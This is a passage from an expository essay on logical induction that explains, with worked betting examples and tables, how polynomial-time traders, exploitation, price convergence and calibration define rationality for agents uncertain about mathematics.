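The bookie can repeat the trade with another day's sentence. Each ticket pays only when a proof settles the sentence. Such a proof always exists, because the agent's program finishes its calculation and a record of that calculation can serve as the proof, but it may appear long after day n. Until a proof rules out the case in which the bet fails, logical induction's measure of the bookie's possible net worth includes that case. On that measure, each open bet puts up to $0.50 at risk.

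A bookie that made one of these bets every day could therefore look deeply in debt, even though it would win every bet. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine theorems whose proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on. If proofs of the sentences being bet on arrived at that pace, only three of the first thousand bets would have paid out by day 1,000. With the other 997 unsettled, the bookie could be down as much as $497 on paper, and the possible loss would keep growing.

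The bookie can avoid this by waiting for each bet to settle before making the next. Its possible net worth then never falls below −$0.50 and rises by at least $0.50 each time a proof arrives, so it has no upper limit. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar precaution in their proofs, where one trader never has more than one share outstanding. Waiting can be very slow. With the same delays, the bookie would bet on days 1, 2 and 12, and the third bet would take about 270 million years to settle. This still counts as exploitation, because the definition sets no deadline.

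It follows that for every computable agent, there is a computable bookie that can exploit it. This is a derivation from the self-referring sentence and the definition of exploitation in *Logical Induction*, not a theorem quoted from the paper. It assumes that the agent is a program that posts a price for each of these sentences and will buy or sell at exactly that price, and that someone eventually proves or refutes each sentence. Conditionalizing doesn't help the agent, because each bet depends on a single day's price and not on how the agent changes its beliefs.

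### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A related argument about calibration has been familiar in the theory of forecasting since 1985. Calibration requires that about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 happen, and likewise for other probabilities. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) recounts Oakes's result that any forecasting system that always gives an answer is miscalibrated on some sequence of outcomes. In one such sequence, the event happens exactly when the system gives it a probability below one half, so its frequency is 100% after those forecasts and 0% after all others.

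The statistician Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster gives probability 1 to its own calibration. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) compares this theorem with a result by Mark Schervish, who showed that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many sequences, and that some sequences defeat all computable systems at once. Dawid replied that these last sequences must in some sense be sparse, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero.

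That is somewhat reassuring for a weather forecaster, since the weather isn't chosen to make the forecasts wrong, but it is less reassuring for an agent facing a bookie, who can choose sentences to bet on so that each one comes out against the agent.

An agent might try to escape by randomizing, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between prices of $0.49 and $0.51. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* reports earlier proofs that a suitable randomized forecasting system can learn any sequence. But this protects the forecaster only if the outcome is fixed without knowledge of its latest random choice. A sentence about the posted price would be true at $0.49 and false at $0.51, so a bookie who read the price before trading would still know which side to take.

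The agent loses whatever price it sets for the self-referring sentence, so the loss isn't evidence that it reasoned badly. A rule that admits every computable bookie fails in the same way as a rule that admits the bookie who peeked under the cup, because both make every computable agent lose. Bayesians and defenders of non-Bayesian agents therefore have the same good reason to exclude some computable bookies. Logical induction excludes this strategy by requiring a trader's orders to vary continuously with the price, so the trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50.

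This doesn't fully answer the reader, because the agent that overreacted to the coin lost $0.15 where a Bayesian agent would have been safe. To make that book, the bookie only had to compute how the agent would respond to each toss, without using a self-referring sentence. Whether the book counts against the agent depends on whether the bookie is allowed to do that computation.

### What the bookie is supposed not to know

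Demski's rule for agents without logical uncertainty seemed to exclude a bookie that wins by having more computing power, because the rule bars the bookie from knowing the agent's future beliefs. But in a reply to a reader, Demski conceded that this condition doesn't really make sense if those beliefs can be computed from the past.

Suppose two bookies have the same evidence: the agent's code and a list of its prices. One has finished computing tomorrow's price, and the other won't finish until next week, so only the first knows what the price will be. The classical bookie is assumed to know all of logic, so it counts as having finished every calculation. If it has the code and the agent will make no observations overnight, it must know tomorrow's price.

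Hiding the code doesn't restore the distinction, because the agent's present beliefs may reveal the code. Suppose the agent is certain that it runs program X, so it prices a ticket on "my program is X" at $1 and gives away tickets on "my program is not X". As before, it prices A at $0.50 today, and program X will output 0.60 for A tomorrow. A bookie who knows only today's prices and logic can work out that output, and can use the free tickets to cover itself in case the agent is wrong about its code.

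| Bookie's trade | If the program is X | If it is not X, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket on A today | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Takes a free $1 ticket on "my program is not X" | $0.00 | +$1.00 |
| Sells the ticket on A tomorrow | +$0.60 | $0.00 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.50 |

The bookie profits in every case, although it started with only the information that the rule allows. To protect itself, the agent would have had to doubt what its own code is, which would be an odd requirement for rationality, or run tomorrow's program today, and then the next day's, which leads back to the demand for logical omniscience.

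The rule also forbids the bookie to know the outcomes of the bets, and this ban fails in the same way when the bets are on digits of pi. One bookie may know a digit that another doesn't only because the first has had time to run more steps of calculation, and the rule doesn't specify how many steps are allowed.

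## The answer of logical induction: polynomial-time traders with limited losses

In logical induction, the bookies are traders with limited computation. Each trader may calculate for longer every day, but the number of steps it takes on day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues, who developed the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, call an agent's prices a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit them. A trader can exploit an agent without ever being certain of winning, but its possible losses must stay within a limit, as in Demski's rule for agents that are uncertain about logic.

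### Prices, proofs and open cases

The agent posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises its prices daily. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The prices reflect what the agent has worked out so far, not everything it could work out. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum.

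A logical inductor's prices don't have to be coherent on any particular day. On day 17 it might price "A and B" at $0.12 and B alone at $0.01 because it hasn't yet learned how "and" works in those sentences.

A deductive process settles the bets. Each day it produces a finite list of sentences that includes the previous day's list. For example, the list for day n might contain every sentence that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Once A is on the list, anyone who has sold a ticket on A owes the holder $1.

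The list also determines which cases matter for a trader. A case (the paper calls it a "world") labels every sentence true or false. It is open on day n if it makes everything on that day's list true and follows the rules for words such as "not", "and" and "or". An open case can be mathematically impossible. Until the list settles the 87,653rd digit of pi, that digit is 7 in some open cases and not in others, although it has only one correct value.

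Hacking also counted only the cases that the agent had not ruled out, so an agent could pass his test by noticing less. In logical induction, the deductive process rules cases out whether or not the agent notices.

### What a trader can do

A trader is a program that receives the day number n and writes a trading strategy for that day. The strategy is a set of formulas that give the number of tickets to buy on each of finitely many sentences, where a negative number means selling. A formula can refer to any price the agent has posted up to and including day n. For example, a strategy for day 7 might buy

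max(0, price of A on day 6 − price of B on day 7)

tickets on some sentence. If the two prices are $0.50 and $0.20, the trader buys 0.3 of a ticket, and if B costs more than A it buys nothing. Besides taking the larger of two numbers, a formula can add, multiply and use fractions, and it can divide by any quantity that is never below 1. Every formula built in this way is continuous, so a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order.

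A trader can profit without estimating whether the sentences it trades are true. One strategy in the paper compares the price of A with the price of "not not A". If A is cheaper by $0.05, the strategy buys 0.05 of a ticket on A and sells 0.05 of a ticket on "not not A". The payouts cancel in every open case, so the trader keeps a quarter of a cent.

Other traders bet on which sentences are true. Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.90, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at $0.05 and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at $0.98. A trader that treats the first sentence as underpriced and the other two as overpriced buys four tickets on the first, and sells three on the second and one on the third. This costs it $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has proved that 1 + 1 = 2, the trader is $0.53 ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 ahead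 if it is false.

The polynomial-time requirement limits how fast a trader's running time may grow, but it sets no fixed cap for any one day. A trader with a limit of n¹⁰⁰ steps can take 10¹⁰⁰ of them on day 10. But from about day 1,000 onwards, a calculation that needs 2ⁿ steps will exceed that limit. A trader can compute the nth digit of pi in polynomial time, so on day n it can know whether that digit is a 7. No known method is fast enough for the digit at position 2ⁿ, so a trader has to bet on that digit without computing it.

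### What counts as exploitation

To find a trader's possible net worth on day n, pick any case that is open that day, count each ticket on a true sentence as $1 and each ticket on a false one as nothing, and add the trader's cash. The trader exploits the agent if the set

{ net worth on day n in case W : n ≥ 1, W open on day n }

is bounded below but not bounded above.

In Garrabrant and colleagues' first example, an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day and a trader buys one ticket a day. Suppose the proof arrives on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which it would lose if the sentence were false. From day 10 onwards the proof rules that out, so every ticket is worth $1. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and its gains keep growing.

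The result is different if the trader buys tickets on a sentence C that the deductive process never proves or refutes. The agent again charges $0.50 every day.

| Day | Spent so far | Net worth if C is true | Net worth if C is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 100 | $50 | +$50 | −$50 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | +$5,000 | −$5,000 |

Both kinds of case stay open forever, so the trader's possible loss grows as fast as its possible gain. The trader is only making a larger and larger bet, so it does not exploit the agent. If unlimited possible gains were enough for exploitation, a trader that sold a ticket on C every day would also count as exploiting the agent, and both traders would do so at any fixed price strictly between $0 and $1.

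The trader does exploit the agent if the price of C falls towards zero. It can buy one ticket when the price is below $0.50, another when it is below $0.25, a third when it is below $0.125, and so on. It never spends more than $1, but the number of tickets it holds grows without limit. Since nobody refutes C, there is always an open case in which all of them pay.

This trader counts as a winner but may never receive any money, because no proof of C ever arrives. Someone who thinks a Dutch book matters only because of the money could therefore reject the example. It is easier to accept if the bets are meant to reveal a fault in the prices, because this agent offers longer and longer odds against a sentence without ever getting a proof that would justify them.

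Some tickets guarantee a gain even though they never pay. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. The trader buys ten tickets on A at $0.20 and ten on B at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of A and B is true in every open case, so the tickets are worth at least $10. If the trader can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the agent.

A trader can also profit from every completed round of trading and still not exploit the agent, if its possible losses have no limit. Suppose the price of a sentence swings between $0.40 and $0.60 forever. The trader buys 10 tickets at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 tickets, then with 1,000, and so on. It makes $2 on the first round and $20 on the second. But after buying the third batch it is down $378 if the sentence is false, and each later batch puts more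 at risk. A trader that never held more than one ticket would exploit the same agent, because its profits would grow without limit while it could lose at most $0.40.

### How exploitation differs from a Dutch book

The agent in the first section priced A at $0.70 and not-A at $0.50, and lost $0.20 whatever happened. This is a Dutch book, but logical induction doesn't count it as exploitation because the gain is limited to $0.20. If the agent corrects its prices the next day, the mistake doesn't violate the logical induction criterion. The same is true if the agent leaves the mistake in place for its first million days, since any one trader can make only a finite amount in that time.

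But in logical induction, a bookie counts even if it can never be sure of winning its next bet. For example, a trader could keep selling tickets on 7 to the agent that prices them at $0.91. If about one in ten digits of pi continues to be a 7, the trader exploits that agent, provided it waits for enough of these tickets to settle before selling more.

Traders also differ from the earlier bookies in what they know. Lewis's bookie had to know the agent's update rule, and the radical probabilists' bookie was not allowed to know the agent's future prices. The traders in logical induction include every program that runs in polynomial time, so some have the agent's complete code written into them. Those traders have the update rule, but in general they can't run it fast enough to learn tomorrow's prices. The time limit also handles the case of the two bookies at the end of the last section, who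 had the same evidence but had done different amounts of calculation, because each may use whatever it can work out in polynomial time.

A trader can combine any finite number of bets each day and continue indefinitely. It can also buy tickets on the agent's own prices, including future ones, because a sentence about what a program will output is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic. The limit on losses rules out the troublesome infinite books. McGee's series of coin bets fails both parts of the definition, since the bookie never gains more than £1 and its possible loss grows with every bet.

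### Setting prices against one trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor by describing an algorithm that sets the inductor's prices. The simplest part of the algorithm deals with one trader. The agent takes the trader's strategy for the day, which specifies how many tickets the trader would buy at any prices the agent might post, and looks for prices at which that strategy can't make money.

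To find them, imagine adjusting each price by the rule

new price = old price + number of tickets ordered,

with anything above $1 cut to $1 and anything below $0 raised to $0. Adding tickets to dollars is odd, as the paper admits, but it works. The rule turns each list of prices between $0 and $1 into another such list, and it is continuous because the strategy is. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list unchanged.

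At those prices, the trader can't gain in any case. If it buys tickets on a sentence, their price must be $1, because otherwise the rule would raise it, and a ticket pays at most $1. If it sells tickets on a sentence, their price must be $0, so it receives nothing for them. It orders nothing on any other sentence.

Suppose one trader orders 0.9 − p tickets on A when the price is p, and another orders (0.3 − p)/2. Together they order 1.05 − 1.5p, which is zero at a price of $0.70. At that price, the first trader buys 0.2 of a ticket and the second sells 0.2 of a ticket, so the agent's own position doesn't change.

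The fixed point may not be a list of fractions that a computer can write down. The agent therefore searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the day's order can't gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any case. Such a list always exists close to the fixed point. It is also possible to check each candidate, because the order mentions finitely many sentences and there are only finitely many ways to label them true or false. The most that the trader can gain over all days is then

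1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

### Setting prices against all of them

The agent can treat a group of traders as one large trader by adding up their orders, but that doesn't protect it from each member individually. In the example with A at $0.70, the first trader makes $0.06 from the second if A is true. If the second trader lost such bets every day, the first could make unlimited profits while their combined gain stayed at zero.

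The algorithm prevents this by giving each trader a budget. Each day it works out how much the trader has left in every open case and how much the day's order could lose there. If the order could lose more than is left, the algorithm shrinks it by the factor

money left / possible loss,

using whichever open case gives the smallest factor. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has lost $0.80 in some open case, and today's order would lose another $0.50 in that case. The algorithm reduces the order to 40% of its size. Because the full order would have exceeded the budget, it also ignores the trader from the next day on.

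A budget of $1 would stop a good trader that has to risk $3 before it begins to make money. The algorithm therefore runs copies of every trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A trader that exploits the agent has some limit on its possible losses, so a copy with a large enough budget is never stopped.

The algorithm then puts the traders in a list and scales down their orders. It multiplies the order of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^−(k+b), so the third trader's $2 copy trades at 1/32 of its normal size. On day n only the first n traders take part. Every trader on the list eventually joins, and missing a finite number of days costs it only a finite amount. The scaled copies together can never lose more than

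sum of b / 2^(k+b) over all k and b = $2.

The agent now sets its prices each day against this combined trader, as if it were the only one, so the combined trader never gains more than $1 over all days. Suppose one copy had a net worth of G dollars in some open case. Its scaled share would be G / 2^(k+b), and the other copies could have lost at most $2 between them. The combined net worth would be at least G / 2^(k+b) − 2. Since that can't exceed $1,

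G ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b).

No copy can make more than this limit, which is finite for every trader, so no trader exploits the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues argue by contradiction and don't state the limit, but it follows from their constants. It can be very large. For the $1 copy of the 100th trader on the list, it is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars.

In this algorithm, the agent uses the proofs from the deductive process only to work out how much each trader has left to spend. It ignores them when it looks for prices that the combined order can't profit from. Traders that bet against theorems run out of money and lose their influence on the prices.

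### How the self-referring sentence gets a price

The self-referring sentence for day n amounts to "the agent's price for this sentence on day n is below $0.50". The strategy that beat every agent in the last section jumps from buying a whole ticket to selling one at $0.50. No price makes its order zero, so the fixed-point method fails.

A continuous strategy has to pass through zero on the way from buying to selling. For example, a trader might buy one ticket below $0.49, sell one above $0.51, and buy 100 × (0.50 − p) tickets at a price p in between. It makes no trade at $0.50. If the price is $0.4999, the sentence is true, but the trader buys only 0.01 of a ticket and gains about half a cent.

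A gain of half a cent is too much after the first week or so, because the agent allows a gain of only 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. If this were the only trader, the price on day 20 would have to be within about $0.00000002 of $0.50. Another trader could switch from buying to selling more steeply, but as long as it switches continuously, there is a price at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price every logical inductor gives the day-n sentence on day n approaches $0.50 as n grows. If the threshold in the sentence is $0.80 instead, the price approaches $0.80.

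The bookie from the last section can still beat this agent by reading every digit of the price, but logical induction excludes that bookie. One way to understand this continuity restriction is that traders see prices only to finite precision. It also covers past prices, so a trader can't wait a day and then react abruptly to yesterday's price. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that something like continuity is necessary for the agent to have accurate beliefs about itself.

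### Why the agent needs more time than the traders

Continuity prevents a trader from reacting abruptly to the posted price, but the trader may still calculate the price itself. If a program could work out the agent's day-n price for the day-n sentence in polynomial time, a trader could run it while writing its strategy, and then write either "buy one ticket" or "sell one ticket". The definition allows this because an order that is the same at every price is continuous. The trader would win every bet, and by waiting for each one to settle, like the bookie in the last section, it would exploit the agent.

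No polynomial-time algorithm can compute a logical inductor's prices, at least if the inductor's axioms can describe computer programs. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state this as a theorem, but it follows from their definitions. Their own algorithm clearly takes longer than polynomial time. On day n it runs the first n traders on its list, giving each as many steps as its polynomial allows, and then searches for prices. From the day a trader joins, the algorithm does all of that trader's calculations and more. Since the list includes traders with every polynomial limit, the algorithm's running time eventually exceeds each limit.

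This answers the reader who asked Demski about a much larger bookie. Such a bookie could exploit a logical inductor, but it doesn't count, because an agent that passes the test has more computing power than any bookie that counts. Some limit on the bookies' computing power is unavoidable, even if it seems to exclude just the bookies the theory can't handle. A trader with enough time could calculate any computable agent's prices in this way, so requiring continuous strategies would not be enough to protect the agent. The limit doesn't have to be polynomial, though.

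### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal". They give no figure because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. The search for prices alone would make the algorithm impractical. If the day's orders mention 50 sentences, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to label them true or false, and the agent may have to check each candidate list of prices against every labeling.

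Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend anyone to use their algorithm. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, in which an ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its observations and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but statisticians use the same general idea when they combine the forecasts of many models. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly suggest taking a small collection of fast traders in a narrow subject and finding approximately stable prices by standard numerical methods. In 2016 they left it to future experiments to test whether this would work. A user also can't direct the algorithm's effort to a chosen problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

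The second difficulty is that nobody can say in general how long a logical inductor takes to reach a good price, and a faster computer would not remove it. Suppose we had a computable rule that took any provable sentence and any margin, such as $0.01, and gave a day after which the price would always be within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether an arbitrary sentence A is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of A and the other for a day on which the price of A was lower than the rule allows for a provable sentence.

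If A is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If A isn't provable, its price settles below $1, because a trader could otherwise exploit the agent by selling tickets on A as the price approached $1. The second search then succeeds for a small enough margin. Either way, we would learn whether A is provable. But no program can decide this for every sentence when the axioms can describe computer programs, so the rule can't exist for any logical inductor over such axioms.

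The limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars doesn't help here, because it restricts how much a trader can win, not how long the winning takes. An agent might lose a cent to a trader every thousand years for a very long time and still satisfy the definition. The classical test needs only one day's prices, but no finite record of prices can show that an agent fails this one, because the agent could post better prices from tomorrow on.

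### Is polynomial time the right limit?

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience. A trader that combines two polynomial-time calculations still runs in polynomial time, which makes the proofs easier. In their 2017 summary, they say that the choice is "not crucial to the definition". The algorithm needs only a deductive process and a way to list the traders, so it would work the same way if the traders were limited to n² steps, or to a number of steps proportional to n. Garrabrant and colleagues note that smaller classes would give "dumber" inductors with better running times.

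The form of the strategies can change too. *Logical Induction* mentions traders whose orders are built from straight-line segments, and traders that never see the prices. The second kind would instead receive random samples of "true" and "false" for each sentence, where the chance of "true" is the agent's probability for that sentence.

The theory supplies a separate standard of rationality for each class of traders, so an agent that is uncertain about logic may meet one standard and fail another. Suppose an agent computes its prices in n⁵ steps and is safe from every trader that runs in time proportional to n. A trader with slightly more than n⁵ steps can calculate the agent's price for each self-referring sentence in advance and exploit the agent, while still running in polynomial time.

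## What these traders prove, and at whose expense

A trader in logical induction may risk a limited loss, so it can bet that an agent will repeat its mistakes. The radical probabilists' bookie couldn't make that bet.

### A trader that buys low and sells high

One trader follows a single sentence, A. It buys a ticket when the price is at or below 1/3 of a dollar, sells it when the price is at or above 2/3, and never holds more than one. If the price swings between these levels forever, the trader exploits the agent, because it makes at least 1/3 of a dollar on every round and is never down more than 1/3 of a dollar.

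But the price may fall to $0.30, where the trader buys, and then settle at $0.25. The trader never gets to sell its ticket at 2/3, and if A is false it loses $0.30.

Demski's proof of convergence in *Radical Probabilism* uses a similar bookie, who bets on a statement when the agent's probability is low and offers to cancel the bet for a small fee when the probability is high. The fee is certain only if the agent's beliefs keep swinging, though Demski describes it as certain. The bookie can't know that the swings will continue, so the radical probabilists had to use the martingale theorem instead.

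In logical induction, the price must converge simply because this trader is permitted. The trader is permitted whatever the price does, because its rule takes very little computing. If the price of A swung between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, this trader would exploit the agent. No permitted trader exploits a logical inductor, so a logical inductor's price can't swing like that. The same argument applies to a trader that buys at $0.500 and sells at $0.501, and to every other pair of fractions. A price that never settled would have to keep crossing at least one of these pairs, so every price settles.

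The proof doesn't require the trader to make money. Against a logical inductor, the trader completes only finitely many rounds and may end up with a ticket on a false sentence. The result is also stronger than the martingale theorem, which showed only that a coherent agent must be certain that its prices will settle, because a logical inductor's prices settle whatever sentences the deductive process produces.

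### Making the trader continuous

A trader that buys a whole ticket at 1/3 and nothing just above it breaks the continuity rule. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sudden decisions with gradual ones. With thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3, their trader orders

(1 − h) × b(p) − h × s(p)

tickets, where h is the number it already holds and p is today's price. The buying factor b(p) is 1 up to a price of 1/3, then falls steadily to 0 at 5/12. The selling factor s(p) is 0 up to 7/12, then rises steadily to 1 at 2/3.

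For example, a trader with no tickets buys half a ticket at a price of $0.375. If the price is the same the next day, it buys another quarter, half of what it still needs to reach one ticket. It always holds between zero and one ticket. It never pays more than 5/12 of a dollar per ticket and never sells for less than 7/12, so it makes at least 1/6 of a dollar on each ticket it buys and resells. It can never lose more than about $0.42.

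A trading strategy has no memory except the price history, so each day's formula must compute the trader's holdings from all the earlier prices. The formula repeats the same few lines for each day so far, and a program can write it out in polynomial time.

The limit on a trader's winnings in the last section also limits the number of price swings. Suppose this trader is tenth on the algorithm's list. Its $1 copy can never make more than 3 × 2¹¹ = $6,144 before scaling, and it makes at least 1/6 of a dollar each time the price goes from below 1/3 to above 2/3. After the trader joins, the price can therefore do this at most about 37,000 times, though the calculation doesn't give a date by which the swings will stop. Other traders have to take the opposite side of its trades, and those that keep selling low and buying high use up their budgets.

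### A Bayesian that never settles

The prices of an agent that conditionalizes can swing forever. In Demski's example, a coin is fair, but the agent is certain that it lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. The agent considers the two equally likely at first and conditionalizes on every toss.

Each head doubles the agent's odds on the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. If there have been d more heads than tails, the agent's price for a ticket on "the coin favors heads" is

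2^d / (1 + 2^d).

The price is 1/2 when heads and tails are level, 2/3 when heads lead by one and 1/3 when tails lead by one. With a fair coin, d is a random walk, so with probability one it returns to zero infinitely often and leaves in each direction infinitely often. The price therefore keeps returning to both 1/3 and 2/3.

If the first nine tosses are tails, heads, heads, tails, tails, tails, heads, heads, heads, the trader that buys at 1/3 and sells at 2/3 trades as follows.

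| After toss | Lead of heads | Agent's price | Trade | Trader's cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | $0.33 | Buys | −$0.33 |
| 3 | +1 | $0.67 | Sells | +$0.33 |
| 5 | −1 | $0.33 | Buys | $0.00 |
| 6 | −2 | $0.20 | None, since it already holds a ticket | $0.00 |
| 9 | +1 | $0.67 | Sells | +$0.67 |

This agent's prices are coherent every day and it updates by conditionalization, so no classical bookie can guarantee a profit against it, even one who knows its update rule. The trader can't guarantee a profit either, but with probability one its winnings grow without limit.

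The trader's profits grow slowly. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the trader completes about 20 rounds on average and makes less than $7. In a million tosses, it completes about 200 rounds and makes about $66. This still counts as exploitation, because the definition sets no time limit.

A deductive process must be computable, so a real coin doesn't strictly fit the definition. But the trader doesn't need randomness. If a machine repeats the sequence heads, tails, tails, heads forever, the agent's price cycles through 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the trader makes $0.33 every four reports.

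### "I gave that world probability zero"

Demski presents the dispute as a dialogue between Jeffrey and a defender of conditionalization. The defender isn't troubled by the example. An agent with these hypotheses gives probability zero to the coin being fair, so the defender sees no reason for it to care how its method performs if the coin is fair.

By its own probabilities, the agent expects to lose nothing to the trader on average. It is certain that its price will eventually settle at $0 or $1. When the price is 1/3, it must therefore think there is an even chance that the price will ever reach 2/3, since half of 2/3 is 1/3. So it regards the purchase as a fair bet, equally likely to gain or lose $0.33. It gives the trader about a one in 730 billion chance of ever completing 20 rounds, the average number completed in the first 10,000 tosses of a fair coin.

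Jeffrey's character replies that the real world is never among an agent's hypotheses, because the world is too big for anything inside it to represent in full. This applies to ideal agents too. If two of them play rock-paper-scissors, they can't both predict each other's moves perfectly.

The defender then makes the weaker claim that the agent doesn't need the true hypothesis as long as one of its hypotheses is the best of the set, because its beliefs will converge on that one. Adding "the coin is fair" to the agent's hypotheses solves the problem. Laplace's rule of succession, which amounts to treating every bias as equally likely at the start, works for a coin of any fixed bias.

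Jeffrey's character answers with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the one before. An agent that uses Laplace's rule would price a ticket on "the coin favors heads" at about $0.98 after the first run and at less than a cent after the second. After the third, the price would be back near $1, and it would keep swinging forever.

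The defender can add a hypothesis about lengthening runs, and Jeffrey's character can look for another counterexample. Demski isn't sure who would win. He mentions a theorem, with many caveats, that no computable prior guarantees convergence if the agent's observations can include logical combinations of other observations. He adds that Solomonoff's predictor might be an exception because it isn't computable.

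On the classical view, a loss counts against an agent only if the agent could have foreseen it from its own beliefs. By that test, the defence works and this Bayesian has done nothing wrong. But unlike the bookie who peeked under the cup, the trader knows nothing about the coin and uses only the agent's past prices, which the agent can also see. As Demski argues, an agent that had watched its price rise and collapse many times could have started to move it less. Keeping the price near 1/2 would also have improved its predictions of the tosses, because the average of its two hypotheses is exactly a fair coin.

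### Coherence in the limit

A logical inductor's prices settle at coherent values. To see why, suppose that an agent's price for A settles at $0.50 and its price for not-A at $0.40. Once both prices are close to these values, a trader can buy one ticket on each sentence every day for about $0.90 in total. In every open case, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader's net worth rises by about $0.10 a day, whether or not anyone ever proves or refutes A.

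This depends on how logical induction values tickets. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market whose tickets paid only on proof would be a market in provability. If the axioms settled neither A nor not-A, both tickets would be worthless, so their correct prices would add up to $0. Logical induction instead values the pair at $1 in each open case, so it keeps the rule that the two probabilities add up to 1.

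To show that the limiting prices are coherent in general, Garrabrant and colleagues use a result that the logician Haim Gaifman proved in 1964. It is enough to check that

- everything the axioms prove has a limiting price of $1;
- everything they refute has a limiting price of $0;
- if they prove that A and B are not both true, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of the other two.

For each way of breaking one of these conditions, there is a trader that waits until the relevant proof has appeared and the prices are close to their limits, then makes the same profitable trade every day. The trader may be unable to tell when the prices have nearly settled. But the class contains a trader for every possible starting day, with the date written into its program, and only one of them needs a suitable date. In their 2017 summary, Garrabrant and colleagues compare this proof to the standard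 Dutch-book arguments, restated in terms of traders.

The trader has to wait for the proof because the same trade can fail without it. Suppose the agent prices A at $0.40 and B at $0.50, and the two sentences are equivalent but the deductive process hasn't proved it. A trader that buys A and sells B takes in $0.10 a day.

| Open case | Trader's gain from each day's trade |
|---|---|
| A and B both true | +$0.10 |
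| A and B both false | +$0.10 |
| A true, B false | +$1.10 |
| A false, B true | −$0.90 |

After 100 days the trader is down $90 in cases of the last kind. If no proof ever arrives, the trader's possible loss grows without limit, so it doesn't exploit the agent. If the proof arrives on day 100, it rules out the last two kinds of case, and from then on the trader gains $0.10 a day in every remaining case. So the agent must eventually bring the two prices together, but this trader doesn't exploit it if it keeps them apart only until the proof arrives.

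The agent has less freedom if the same relationship recurs. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes a new pair of sentences every day, and the axioms prove each pair equivalent, although the proofs are very long. A trader can bet on one pair, wait for its proof, and then bet on a new one. If the agent's day-n prices for the two sentences in the nth pair differed by more than $0.10 infinitely often, this trader would exploit the agent, never risking more than $0.90 at a time and gaining at least $0.10 with each proof. The same applies to any smaller gap. So the difference between the two prices on day n must shrink towards zero as n grows, even if the proof for that day's pair is thousands of years away.

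Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for a wide range of relationships. For example, if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the day-n prices of its three possible outputs on input n add up to about $1 as n grows, long before anyone has finished running it. They also prove that if a polynomial-time program lists only theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, he had reason to believe the later ones before he could check them.

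### Calibration

Suppose 90% of the sentences an agent prices at $0.80 turn out to be true. A trader that buys a ticket on each of them gains $0.20 nine times out of ten and loses $0.80 the other time, for an average profit of $0.10 per ticket. Demski notes that this isn't a typical Dutch book, because the bookie risks money.

The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues prove applies to a sequence of sentences, one for each day. A polynomial-time program must be able to list them, and the axioms must prove or refute every one. The theorem also uses a band of prices, such as $0.79 to $0.81. The nth sentence gets a weight that depends on its price on day n. The weight is 0 if the price is outside the band and 1 if it is well inside, and it changes gradually near the edges. The weights must add up to infinity, which requires the agent to keep setting prices in the band.

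By the theorem, if the weighted share of true sentences among the first n converges as n grows, its limit lies between 0.79 and 0.81. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some number in that range infinitely often. So an agent isn't a logical inductor if, in the long run, 90% of the sentences it prices at $0.80 are true, though an agent with that record over only its first million sentences might be one.

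The Bayesian with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin is badly calibrated too, although by Dawid's theorem it is certain throughout that it is well calibrated. Its price for "the next toss will be heads" always lies between 1/3 and 2/3. A random walk spends most of its time far from zero, so the agent is usually almost certain of one hypothesis or the other, and its price is close to $0.67 or $0.33. At either price, the coin lands heads half the time. A trader that sells tickets on heads whenever they cost more than $0.50 and buys whenever they cost less makes about $1,600 on average in 10,000 tosses, while the trader that waited for the swings made less than $7.

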